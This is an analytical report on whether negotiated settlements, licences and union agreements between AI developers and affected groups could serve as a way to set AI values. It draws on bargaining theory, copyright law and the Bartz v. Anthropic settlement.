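# Bargained agreements between AI developers and affected groups as a model for AI alignment

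## The proposal and the ideas it relies on

In September 2026 Suno, whose AI models turn written requests into songs, launched a new generation of models and announced that it would retire all its earlier ones. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Suno had committed to this in November 2025, when it settled a copyright lawsuit with the record company Warner Music Group.

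In the past few years, AI developers have settled lawsuits, bought licences, honoured requests to leave material out of training and shared revenue with people whose work or likeness their systems use. Unions have also bargained with employers over AI at work. These agreements suggest a possible approach to AI alignment, which means making an AI system act on the goals, values or rules that it ought to follow. If a record company can negotiate over what a music model learns from, perhaps negotiation between developers and the people their systems affect is a good way to decide what values an AI system should have in general. The idea has no standard statement, and its parts come from philosophers' work on agreement, the economics of bargaining and the practice of copyright and labour law.

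*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) divides alignment into a technical problem and a normative one. The technical problem is how to make a system follow a given set of values or instructions. The normative problem is which values to choose, and by what procedure, when people disagree about the right thing to do. Bargaining is a proposed answer to the normative problem. It would have to produce a value specification, which is a statement of goals, values or rules in a form that can shape training or behaviour.

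Alignment also depends on whose values a system serves. Gabriel and colleagues treat it as a relation among four parties: the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society, including people who never use the assistant. On their account, an assistant is misaligned if it serves its user faithfully while harming strangers, or enriches its developer while harming its user. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. A system can perform well and be open to inspection yet still pursue one group's goals to the detriment of another. On this view, no design solves the problem permanently, so institutions have to manage it by settling how developers set objectives and how affected communities can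 contest them. Bargaining between developers and affected groups could be one such institution. Research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to take account of many people's differing values instead of one averaged set, starts from a similar premise.

In this report, an affected group consists of the people whose interests an AI system affects, whether or not they have a legal claim. A party is someone who negotiates an agreement or is bound by one through a representative. Many people in an affected group are not party to any agreement.

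### How a model gets its behaviour

A generative model produces text, images, music or similar content. Developers instil most of its behaviour in stages, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), rather than writing it out as rules. They first collect and filter a very large body of examples. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, known as weights, whenever the model makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little instruction in how to use it.

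That instruction comes in post-training. Developers train the base model further on selected examples of the conduct they want. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they don't. "Prefer" is slightly misleading. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters usually judge whether an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, not whether they would enjoy it as customers. Whoever writes the criterion therefore has a good deal of the influence over how the model behaves.

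Some developers write their criteria down at length. Anthropic has what it calls a constitution for its model Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the company uses the text directly in training, to create artificial training examples and to rank the model's responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

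Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, with filters that block certain requests or outputs and terms of service that limit what customers may do. After release, the developer monitors how the product performs and updates it.

Outsiders could have a say at any of these stages. At the start, owners of training material can supply it or refuse to. Suno's new models contain no data from Universal or Sony, two record companies that were still suing it at the launch, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). During feedback, members of an affected group could do the rating themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss selecting raters from the people most directly affected by the potential harms, partly because they tend to know more about those harms. Outsiders can also influence written principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI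 surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. Anthropic wrote its constitution with help from outside experts in areas where AI poses higher risks, as Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reported. Once a model is in use, a developer can agree to block certain requests, as Suno does with direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist.

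These entry points differ in what they can achieve and what they cost. Withholding a recording keeps a model from learning from it, but leaves nearly everything about the model's conduct open. A filter can stop a particular output without changing the underlying model. A company can change a filter while the product is running, whereas a promise about training data made after training may oblige the company to train a new model.

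### Four arrangements

In the arrangements below, outsiders have leverage because they hold something that a developer or employer wants, whether a legal claim, a permission or their labour. Survey respondents and expert advisers don't have this leverage and can be ignored.

A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal claim, usually in exchange for payment. The claimant gives up the claims listed in a clause called the release. The defendant sometimes also promises to change its conduct, as Suno did. Both sides give up the chance of winning in court and avoid the risk of losing.

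A licence is permission to use something on stated terms. The owner gives access and, in effect, promises not to sue over any use within those terms. The developer pays a fee or a share of revenue. With a revenue share, the owner's income depends on how much the product earns. One deal can be both a settlement and a licence. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* describes an agreement that ended the lawsuit between them and provided for new, licensed models.

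An opt-out is a rule that allows use unless the person objects. The developer gives up the material of those who object, and everyone else gives permission by saying nothing, generally without payment. This is hardly a bargain, since the two sides need never speak to each other, but like the others, it assumes that the people concerned have in some sense agreed. An opt-in forbids use unless the person agrees. The Warner deal applies an opt-in to artists' names, voices and likenesses in new AI-generated songs.

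A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers that sets pay and conditions for a whole group of workers, including those who voted against it. The workers agree to work on these terms and often promise not to strike while the contract runs. The employer accepts limits on its freedom to manage, which may include limits on using AI to do or imitate the workers' jobs. Most employers buy AI systems from other companies, so their promises govern how they use a system but do not bind the company that trained it.

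### Two senses of precedent

It is natural to call deals like these precedents, and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, a higher court's ruling on a point of law is a precedent, which the courts beneath it must follow. A settlement sets no precedent, because the parties end the dispute themselves and no judge decides whether the defendant broke the law. Later courts can decide that question either way. Some settlements need a judge's approval, notably in American class actions, where a few people sue on behalf of many, but the judge assesses whether the terms are fair to the larger group and doesn't decide who was right. A settlement also doesn't bind outsiders, so Universal and Sony could continue their case after Warner settled.

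In everyday speech a precedent is an example that others copy, and settlements can be very influential in this way. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) offers Suno's work with its industry partners as a "blueprint" for AI and music, though Shulman is Suno's chief executive and has an interest in others following it. There are some signs of imitation. The music company Believe blocked distribution of songs made with Suno in April 2026, but by September it was a partner in the new models (Axios, *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

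Bargained agreements could be a precedent for alignment only in the everyday sense, because no court or developer has to follow them in later cases. They are worth following only to the extent that the new case resembles the old one, and that has to be shown each time. Warner negotiated with a lawsuit and a catalogue that Suno could use, while someone rejected by an automated hiring system may have neither.

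### The argument

Put as strictly as possible, the case for bargaining has four premises:

1. A term reached by bargaining expresses what the affected group wants.
2. The people who bargain speak for the people affected.
3. Freely given agreement makes the term legitimate: it gives those whom the term binds reason to accept it even if they dislike it.
4. The developer can carry the term into the AI system.

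Therefore bargaining is a sound way to specify values for AI.

The premises make a chain, from what people want to what a machine does, and the conclusion needs every link.

Premise 1 assumes that bargains are better evidence of what matters to people than the signals developers usually rely on. Gabriel and colleagues warn that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing it, and that preferences can be misinformed, harmful or simply adapted to circumstances. Asking people directly is also problematic, because their answers depend on the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, but might answer differently if also asked to weigh the legal and moral considerations. Someone who bargains has to give up one thing to get another, which at least shows that the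 term they bargained for mattered to them. It is harder to say whether it shows what they want or only what they could get.

Premise 2, which is about representation, is almost trivially true when a novelist licenses her own book, but far less obvious when a company negotiates over recordings that hundreds of other people made. Suno's product chief told Music Business Worldwide that Warner worked out which music to provide for training, and that the rightsholders are responsible for distributing the money. How much a singer benefits from the arrangement depends on the singer's relationship with Warner.

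Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest to advocating premise 3, arguing that AI systems should follow normative standards that all relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed upon. They place this within contractualism, broadly the view that principles are right when people could all agree to them, or none could reasonably reject them, under fair conditions. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over the copying of their work, however much the majority would enjoy the results. But they discuss political and moral agreement, and do not offer licences or lawsuit settlements as examples. They also go further than premise 3 by requiring agreement to be fair and impartial. An agreement can be free, in the sense that nobody was forced to sign it, without being either.

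On premise 4, some terms are much easier for a developer to carry out than others. Switching off an old model is a definite act that an outsider can more or less check. "Treat musicians with respect" would be harder to carry out, because somebody would have to decide what counts as respect, turn that decision into training examples or criteria, and then find out whether the model had learned it.

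The conclusion is also ambiguous. On a modest reading, bargaining is a sound way to settle particular uses, such as whose recordings go into the training data or whose voice a model may imitate. On an ambitious reading, it could supply an AI system's values in general, including how a chatbot should answer a frightened patient or when it should refuse a request. Alignment researchers need something closer to the ambitious reading, but the Suno agreement supports at most the modest one, since its public terms are about music, likenesses, downloads and money.

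Even so, bargaining is attractive because it actually takes place, whereas some alternatives are hypothetical by design. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to list everyone involved in a situation, list the possible actions, and simulate the negotiation these people would have if they were rational and sought mutual benefit. The model must treat all of them as present even where the story says they are absent. This method takes few resources and can include people whom no negotiator would ever reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such hypothetical agreements because real negotiations take many resources and never cover every case. But a simulated musician cannot turn the offer down or raise a grievance that the model failed to think of.

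Bargains are also enforceable. A party to a contract can sue over a broken term, while people who answer a developer's survey have no remedy if the developer ignores the results. The people making the bargain have something at stake, so they have reason to read the terms closely and notice when the other side breaks them.

Perhaps the main advantage of bargaining is that it requires little goodwill from anyone. A developer has to want to serve all of humanity impartially before it will build a system that does so, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is unrealistic given the commercial and political pressures on every company capable of building one. An agreement can work between self-interested parties, provided each does better by keeping it than by abandoning it.

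## What a bargain measures: wants, prices and threats

According to Premise 1, a term reached by bargaining expresses what the affected group wants. The economics of bargaining gives us a way to check this, because it separates what people want from what they can do if the talks fail. Both affect the terms, and in some common legal situations the terms depend only on the second.

### The bargaining problem

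A bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible outcomes and a disagreement point. Each outcome is a pair of utilities, which are numbers for how good it is for each side. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Neither side has reason to accept less than that, but many outcomes are usually better for both, and they prefer different ones.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose in 1950. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the two sides' utilities under a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises

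(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

which is the product of the two gains. If there are 20 units of gain to share, an equal split gives a product of 100, while a split of 19 and 1 gives only 19.

Nash derived the formula from four axioms, or required properties, and proved that no other rule satisfies them all. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, describes three of them as mostly undisputed. No feasible outcome may be better for both sides than the chosen one. Swapping the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" must make no difference. Changing the units of one side's utility, such as counting in euros instead of dollars, must make no difference either. The fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has had critics since the 1950s. It requires the choice to stay the same if outcomes other than the chosen one become unavailable.

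The main alternative, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got. It replaces the contested axiom with the requirement that a side must not end up with less when the possible deals improve in its favour. A third rule, the egalitarian solution, makes the smallest gain as large as possible. This requires comparing the two sides' units of utility, which the other two rules do not require.

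Steinerberger gives an example in which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are as far apart as they can be. Utilities are scaled so that the most each player could get is 1. Player 2 can have the full 1 while Player 1 gets a half, and any further gain for Player 1 reduces Player 2's utility by twice as much. The Nash solution gives Player 1 a half and Player 2 the full 1, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player two thirds. Steinerberger remarks that the Nash solution perhaps overemphasises Player 2's advantage while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores it, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

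The choice among the three rules matters less here than it might seem, because they all measure gains from the disagreement point, so anything that moves this point can change the result.

### The same loss at five prices

Suppose a developer gains 100 from using a group's works and the group loses 20 by it, through lost sales, say, or distress that its members would put at that figure. Suppose also that the law requires permission. Without a deal the developer cannot use the works, and both sides stay at zero. With a deal at price *p*, the developer gains 100 − *p* and the group gains *p* − 20. The Nash price maximises

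(100 − *p*)(*p* − 20),

which gives *p* = 60, midway between the least the group would accept and the most the developer would pay. Each side ends up 40 ahead. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also give 60, because money passes from one side to the other one for one.

This price depends equally on the group's loss and the developer's gain. If the loss were 40, the price would be 70. If the developer found a way to earn 200 from the same works, the price would rise to 110, although nothing had changed for the group. The price also depends on the group's need. Suppose its members are short of money, so that the first payments matter far more to them than later ones, and the group's utility is the square root of its net gain. The Nash price then falls from 60 to about 47. The members are paid less for the same loss because they are more anxious to avoid getting nothing.

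Now suppose the developer has already used the works, and the group's fallback is a lawsuit. The group has a chance *q* of winning damages *L*. The case would cost the developer *c*₁ and the group *c*₂ in legal fees. If they go to court, the developer can expect 100 − *qL* − *c*₁, and the group −20 + *qL* − *c*₂. If they settle at price *p*, the developer has 100 − *p* and the group has −20 + *p*. Subtract each side's fallback from its settlement payoff, and the product to maximise is

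(*qL* + *c*₁ − *p*)(*p* − *qL* + *c*₂).

The 100 and the 20 have both cancelled out, because each side has them whether it settles or sues. The price is

*p* = *qL* + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/2,

or expected damages plus half the difference in legal costs. With damages of 80 and equal costs, the price is 20, 40 or 60 when the chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. It would be the same if the group had lost 2 or 2,000.

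If the use is lawful, the group has nothing to sell. The developer keeps its 100 without a deal, and the price is zero.

| Legal position | Developer without a deal | Group without a deal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission required | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Use already made, 0.75 chance of damages | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Use already made, 0.5 chance | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Use already made, 0.25 chance | 80 | 0 | 20 |
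| Use lawful | 100 | −20 | 0 |

The group loses 20 from the use in every row. The lawsuit rows leave out legal costs, which are the same for both sides. Someone who saw only a payment of 60 couldn't tell whether it came from a negotiation over permission or from a strong lawsuit.

Harm can still affect a settlement through *L* if courts set damages to match it. In American copyright cases they often don't, because the law allows statutory damages, which Lemley and Noti-Victor, two law professors writing in ProMarket in 2025, put at $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work. An owner can get them only by registering the work with the Copyright Office in time. Two novelists might each lose 20 and have an even chance of winning in court, but only one registered in time. If that novelist could win 80 in statutory damages and the other only the actual loss, their settlements would be 40 and 10.

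A court might also order the developer to stop. If stopping would spare the group its loss, and legal costs are again equal, the price is 60*q*, which is the permission price multiplied by the developer's chance of losing the case. This price again reflects the group's loss. If the harm has already happened and stopping cannot undo it, the price is 50*q* and no longer depends on the loss. The group is then selling relief from a court order, which is valuable to the developer whether or not the group still cares about the model.

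These formulas assume that the group would sue. If it has a one-in-four chance of winning 80, its expected damages are 20. If the case would cost the group 30, going to court would leave it worse off, and a developer that knows this can offer nothing. Many people with small claims are in this position, and class actions exist partly so that they can share the cost.

Finally, the price depends on who else is selling. *Market Design for AI* (2026) highlights the market power of AI firms and the correlation between different creators' content. Suppose in the example that two groups own works that would serve the developer equally well. If they bargain separately, each can undercut the other until the price is close to 20, the amount of the loss. If they bargain as one, and the developer still needs only one set of works, the price goes back to 60. Illustrators who accept 20 in the first case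 may mind the use just as much as those who get 60 in the second.

### Permission or compensation

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed named the two kinds of protection in these examples. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it without the owner's consent if they pay a price that a court or another public body sets. Calabresi and Melamed also described inalienable things, which their holders may not sell at all, as is the case with votes.

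The two rules differ most for people who do not want to sell. If the group would lose 150 instead of 20, there is no deal under a property rule, because the developer would pay at most 100, and the works stay unused. Under a liability rule with damages of 80, the developer uses the works, pays the damages and ends up 20 better off, while the group ends up 70 worse off. The same problem is more severe for someone who would refuse at any price. A property rule protects them completely but produces no price that records their objection, while the price under a liability rule is somebody else's estimate of their loss.

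Liability rules may still be justified. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a thousand owners whose plots a nearby town wanted to turn into a park. The park might be worth more than all the plots together, but each owner has reason to hold out for a larger share, and one refusal can stop the project. Compulsory purchase at a fair valuation lets the town build the park. Training data raises this problem on a far larger scale. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted to the court hearing a group of cases against OpenAI, the copyright scholar Sag (2026) even calls content licensing at internet scale impossible.

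The strength of a refusal depends on its timing. Before training, one illustrator's refusal does the developer little harm, since it can leave her pictures out. After training, the same illustrator could demand a great deal if a court would order the developer to withdraw the model. If the court would only award damages, she is in practice under a liability rule, whatever rule the law set at the outset.

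Thomson Reuters, which runs the legal research service Westlaw, is a real example of an owner who wouldn't sell. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts that ROSS Intelligence, a start-up building an AI search engine for lawyers, asked for a licence to train on Westlaw content. Thomson Reuters refused, and ROSS bought training material from another company instead. That company wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court judgments. Its writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a case. Thomson Reuters sued, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that this was not fair use.

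Thomson Reuters evidently refused in order to protect its business from a competitor, not because it objected to AI training as such. According to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search function on the headnotes, and ROSS advertised itself as a direct alternative to Westlaw. So even a flat refusal can be hard to interpret, though it at least shows that no acceptable offer had been made.

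### When deals change the law

In American copyright law, the deals themselves help determine the legal position, which the example treated as fixed before the talks began.

Whether training on copyrighted work needs permission depends on fair use, a doctrine that excuses some copying. Courts consider four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. The most obvious market harm is lost sales, but Lemley and Noti-Victor explain that courts increasingly also count lost licence fees, provided a market for such licences exists or is developing. When an AI company buys a licence, it adds to the evidence that such a market exists, which strengthens the case that everyone needs a licence.

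Under the settlement formula, an owner with a 0.25 chance of winning 80 settles for 20. If later courts take that payment as a sign of a market, and the next owner's chance rises to 0.5, the next settlement will be 40, even though nobody has suffered more than before. Conversely, a firm ruling that training is fair would reduce both *q* and the price to zero.

In the OpenAI litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief that "robust licensing markets for AI training exist". It cites deals including Amazon's with the New York Times and OpenAI's own partnership with the publisher Axel Springer. Sag replies in the same litigation that a licence bought to get access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not establish any broader market. This seems right as a matter of inference. If a developer pays 20 because a court might award 80, the payment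 shows that the developer took the lawsuit seriously, and it would be odd for a court to treat it as proof that the lawsuit was sound.

The owners also have a reasonable argument. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement in AI training, contends that developers who assemble datasets for free bypass a market that now exists and deprive owners of income from it. It relies on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 case about an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost licence fees, but tried to avoid circularity by looking only at markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". If photocopying licences are easy to buy and most companies buy them, a company that doesn't is saving money at the publishers' expense.

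Critics answer that this limit has little effect, because almost any use can acquire a market once enough cautious companies pay for it. Lemley and Noti-Victor object that fair use would then protect only uses that are too much trouble to license, however valuable the others are. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases, so this is partly an advocate's argument, but its logic doesn't depend on who makes it.

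Judges have disagreed about whether the loss of licence fees for AI training counts as harm. In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training language models on books was fair use, and neither counted the lost fees. The trial judge in the ROSS case did count them. Skadden reported that ROSS lost partly because it had not produced enough evidence that there was no potential market for training data. According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), the Third Circuit found on appeal that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI was "rapidly developing". It did so even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to outsiders. Mills overstates the decision by presenting it as a general rule against training wherever a market exists. Judge Montgomery-Reeves calls it "no more than an ordinary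 copyright case", bases the result on ROSS's plan to compete directly for a very similar purpose, and notes that ROSS's system did not generate new text.

Deals do not create the right by themselves, either. When Google scanned millions of books to build a search tool, it agreed to a settlement with authors and publishers that would have set up a licensing scheme. A judge rejected the settlement, and the appeals court later held that Google's use was fair, even though the parties had imagined a market for it.

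The feedback gives both sides reasons to sign that have little to do with harm. Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that a large AI company may pay for what it could take for free because smaller rivals will then have to pay too, and can less easily afford it. They call this anticompetitive acquiescence, and concede that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution. If the use in the example is lawful, but the precedent is worth 30 to the developer because it burdens rivals, the Nash price is 15, half of that value, whatever the group loses. For owners, *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (2026) describes "procedural market-making", in which authors who joined the $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic also helped to establish a market that may bring them further payments.

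### Threat advantage and a fair starting point

The philosopher John Rawls objected to this feature of bargaining in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He argued that a principle of justice has to settle competing claims by relevant facts about people and their situation, which do not include their capacity to intimidate.

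Rawls had in mind a 1955 case in which another philosopher, Richard Braithwaite, used bargaining theory to divide evenings between two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who could hear each other through the wall. Each would most like to play alone. But Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather neither play. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls pointed out that if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, the same reasoning would let him play as often as he liked. Rawls thought the theory lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

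A developer that has already trained its model is in a position rather like Matthew's. It can carry on if the talks fail, so the group has to find some way to make carrying on worse for the developer.

One can accept everything Rawls says about justice and still use Nash's formula to predict what self-interested bargainers will do. But that prediction alone is a problem for premise 1. If the terms depend on threats, anyone who reads them as a record of what people want will mistake a weak bargaining position for indifference.

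David Gauthier tried to keep bargaining as a basis for morality but repair its starting point. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that rational people would settle on a rule that, for two parties, coincides with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But they must start from a position that satisfies the proviso, a condition Gauthier adapted from John Locke. The proviso forbids people to better their own situation by leaving someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. People must therefore exclude gains from force or fraud before they start bargaining.

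Gauthier's reason was partly practical. He argued that an agreement that reflects coercion lasts only while the coercion continues. In his example, masters offer to free their slaves in return for continued service on better terms. Both sides would be better off than under slavery. But once the masters have given up their whips, the former slaves have no reason to keep a promise they made only because of the whips.

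What the proviso requires of an AI developer is unclear. In the example, the group would have been at zero if the developer didn't exist, so the proviso appears to rule out a starting point of −20. If it means that the developer may not use the works without agreement, both sides start at zero and the price is 60. If it means only that the developer must compensate the group for its loss, the price is 20 and the developer keeps the rest. But if the loss comes from competition, because customers now buy pictures from the model instead of from illustrators, it may not count as worsening under the proviso. People who lose customers to a cheaper rival are worse off, but few would say that the rival has wronged them. The price could then be zero.

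Copying makes this especially difficult, because the illustrator still has all her pictures afterwards. American courts face much the same question in cases about market dilution, where a flood of AI-generated substitutes lowers the value of human work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the judge in the Meta case thought a plaintiff who proved such dilution might well succeed. Sag considers individual copyrights a poor fit for such a collective and speculative harm. Gauthier's condition improves on raw threats because it excludes some indefensible starting points. But it requires first deciding which harms count, which is a large part of what a value specification was supposed to settle.

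Researchers can also use bargaining formulas that involve no threats. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) treat groups of people as players who must share a single predictive model. The disagreement point is a crude baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and a group's ideal is the model that would suit it best. In one test, they used age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. Predictions for non-white workers had about ten times as much room for improvement. A standard method, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's ideal, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave each group 57% of its possible improvement.

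One advantage here is that no worker gets less because of a weak lawsuit. But the workers didn't bargain. The researchers chose the baseline and decided that accuracy was what each group wanted. If an outside authority has to pick a fair starting point and calculate the result, the process loses much of what made real bargains attractive, including the chance to refuse.

### What a price can still reveal

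A bargain still allows some inferences. If people are free to refuse, understand the terms and accept a price of 60, their loss is probably no more than 60. If they turn down 60, either their loss is greater or they expect a better offer. The developer's agreement likewise shows that the deal is worth at least 60 to it. These inferences only set bounds, which can be wide. In the example, the group's loss was a third of the price it accepted.

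An outsider would also need to know the developer's gain to estimate the loss more closely. Under Nash's rule the permission price is the midpoint between the loss and the gain, so a price of 60 and a gain of 100 imply a loss of 20. Developers have little reason to publish their gain, and the calculation is reliable only if the two sides do settle at the midpoint.

A settlement price is better evidence about the law. Outsiders who know the possible damages and the rough cost of the case can infer *q*, the chance of success that both sides had in mind. A payment of 40 against possible damages of 80 suggests that the lawyers gave the claim about an even chance. This is useful to the next claimant, but a developer would learn little from it about whose objections to take most seriously. If the developer ranked people by the size of their settlements, novelists with registered copyrights would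 come far ahead of people its product had hurt more but who had no legal claim.

The most informative evidence comes from what people give up within a single negotiation. Suppose a group of singers could have 60 for an unrestricted licence, but chooses 45 with a promise that the model will not imitate their voices. The promise is worth at least 15 to them. This inference holds whether their bargaining position is strong or weak, because their fallback is the same in both versions of the deal. Their choice also shows a preference about what the model does, which a sum of money alone would not.

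This measure is still in money, so a singer who is behind on the rent may take the extra 15 even though she cares as much about her voice as a singer who can afford to turn it down. Outsiders can seldom make the comparison, because settlement and licence terms are generally confidential, as Lemley and Noti-Victor observe. When the parties publish anything, it is usually the signed deal without the rejected offers.

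## Settlement of past claims: Bartz v. Anthropic

Class actions are an exception to this secrecy, because the parties must show a judge their agreement and answer objections in public. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the largest copyright class settlement in history, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright holders of books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Anyone can read the terms, the judges' reasons for approving them, and many of the objections.

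### How the claim arose

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Anthropic started collecting books soon after its founding in January 2021. Its cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another pirate site, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

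By 2024 the company had become warier, and it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way of getting books. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, and paid contractors to cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

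The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Alsup held that training language models on their books was fair use, because the models learned from the books to produce something different, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had given users copies of their work. Scanning the print books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since each digital file replaced a paper copy that the company had destroyed. But he ruled that the company had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies, even if it later used some of them for training.

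This ruling determined which legal claims the authors could bargain with. On Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic would have owed them nothing if it had bought and scanned a used copy of every book, even though its models could have learned the same things. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reported that some authors considered the payment small compensation for the big, continuing threat they saw in generative AI. Anthropic paid to settle the authors' strong legal claim over the downloading, but they had no strong claim against that broader threat.

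### The terms

Alsup allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of other owners. The two sides signed a term sheet on 25 August 2025, before the piracy claim reached trial. Anthropic would pay the $1.5 billion in instalments. It would also destroy the files it had taken from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies of them, except where the law required it to preserve evidence.

*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín signed on 20 July, defines the class as owners of the exclusive right to reproduce a book that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi. The book must have an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent, and appear on the Works List of 482,460 titles compiled for the case. It must also have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three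 months of publication.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies, or about fifteen for every title on the list. That ratio exaggerates how many authors the settlement left out, because the copies include duplicates. Still, many different books failed the conditions, most obviously those never registered in the United States. Alsup required registration so that every book in the class would qualify for statutory damages and the authors could prove their case for all of them with the same kind of evidence.

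Many real authors are therefore in the same situation as the two novelists in the example, who had the same loss although only one registered in time. Some authors were left out because of their publisher's paperwork. *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), an update from Writer Beware, a blog that follows the case for authors, reports that Macmillan admitted that missing registrations were "largely our mistake" and promised to pay the affected authors what they would have received.

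The release ends class members' claims over what Alsup called past AI inputs, meaning the piracy and copying of their books up to the point where a model produces output. They keep any claims about outputs and about anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) points out that the release is broader than the piracy claim that was heading for trial, because it includes past copying for training. The class therefore gave up the chance to have a higher court overturn Alsup's fair-use ruling for these books.

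The fund comes to about $3,100 per listed book before costs. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Alsup compared this with what a jury might have awarded. The usual statutory minimum of $750 a work falls to $200 if the infringement was innocent, and the maximum of $150,000 applies only if it was wilful. The total for the whole list could therefore range from $96 million to $72 billion, or the authors could lose and get nothing. In line with the formula for settlement prices, the parties and the judges discussed damages and risk, and did not have to estimate how much a particular writer had lost from the copying.

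Every listed book gets the same amount, whether it is a bestseller or a forgotten monograph. Alsup thought this fair because Anthropic had pirated them all in the same way, and it is a sensible rule for dividing damages. But the payment doesn't reflect how much each owner minded, so an author who is appalled by AI gets the same as one who uses it every day.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million of the fund, then lowered their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the second figure would be a windfall and awarded $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. She also awarded the three lead authors $15,000 each, instead of the $50,000 each had requested. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* quotes a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that $3,127 would remain for each claimed book after all fees and expenses.

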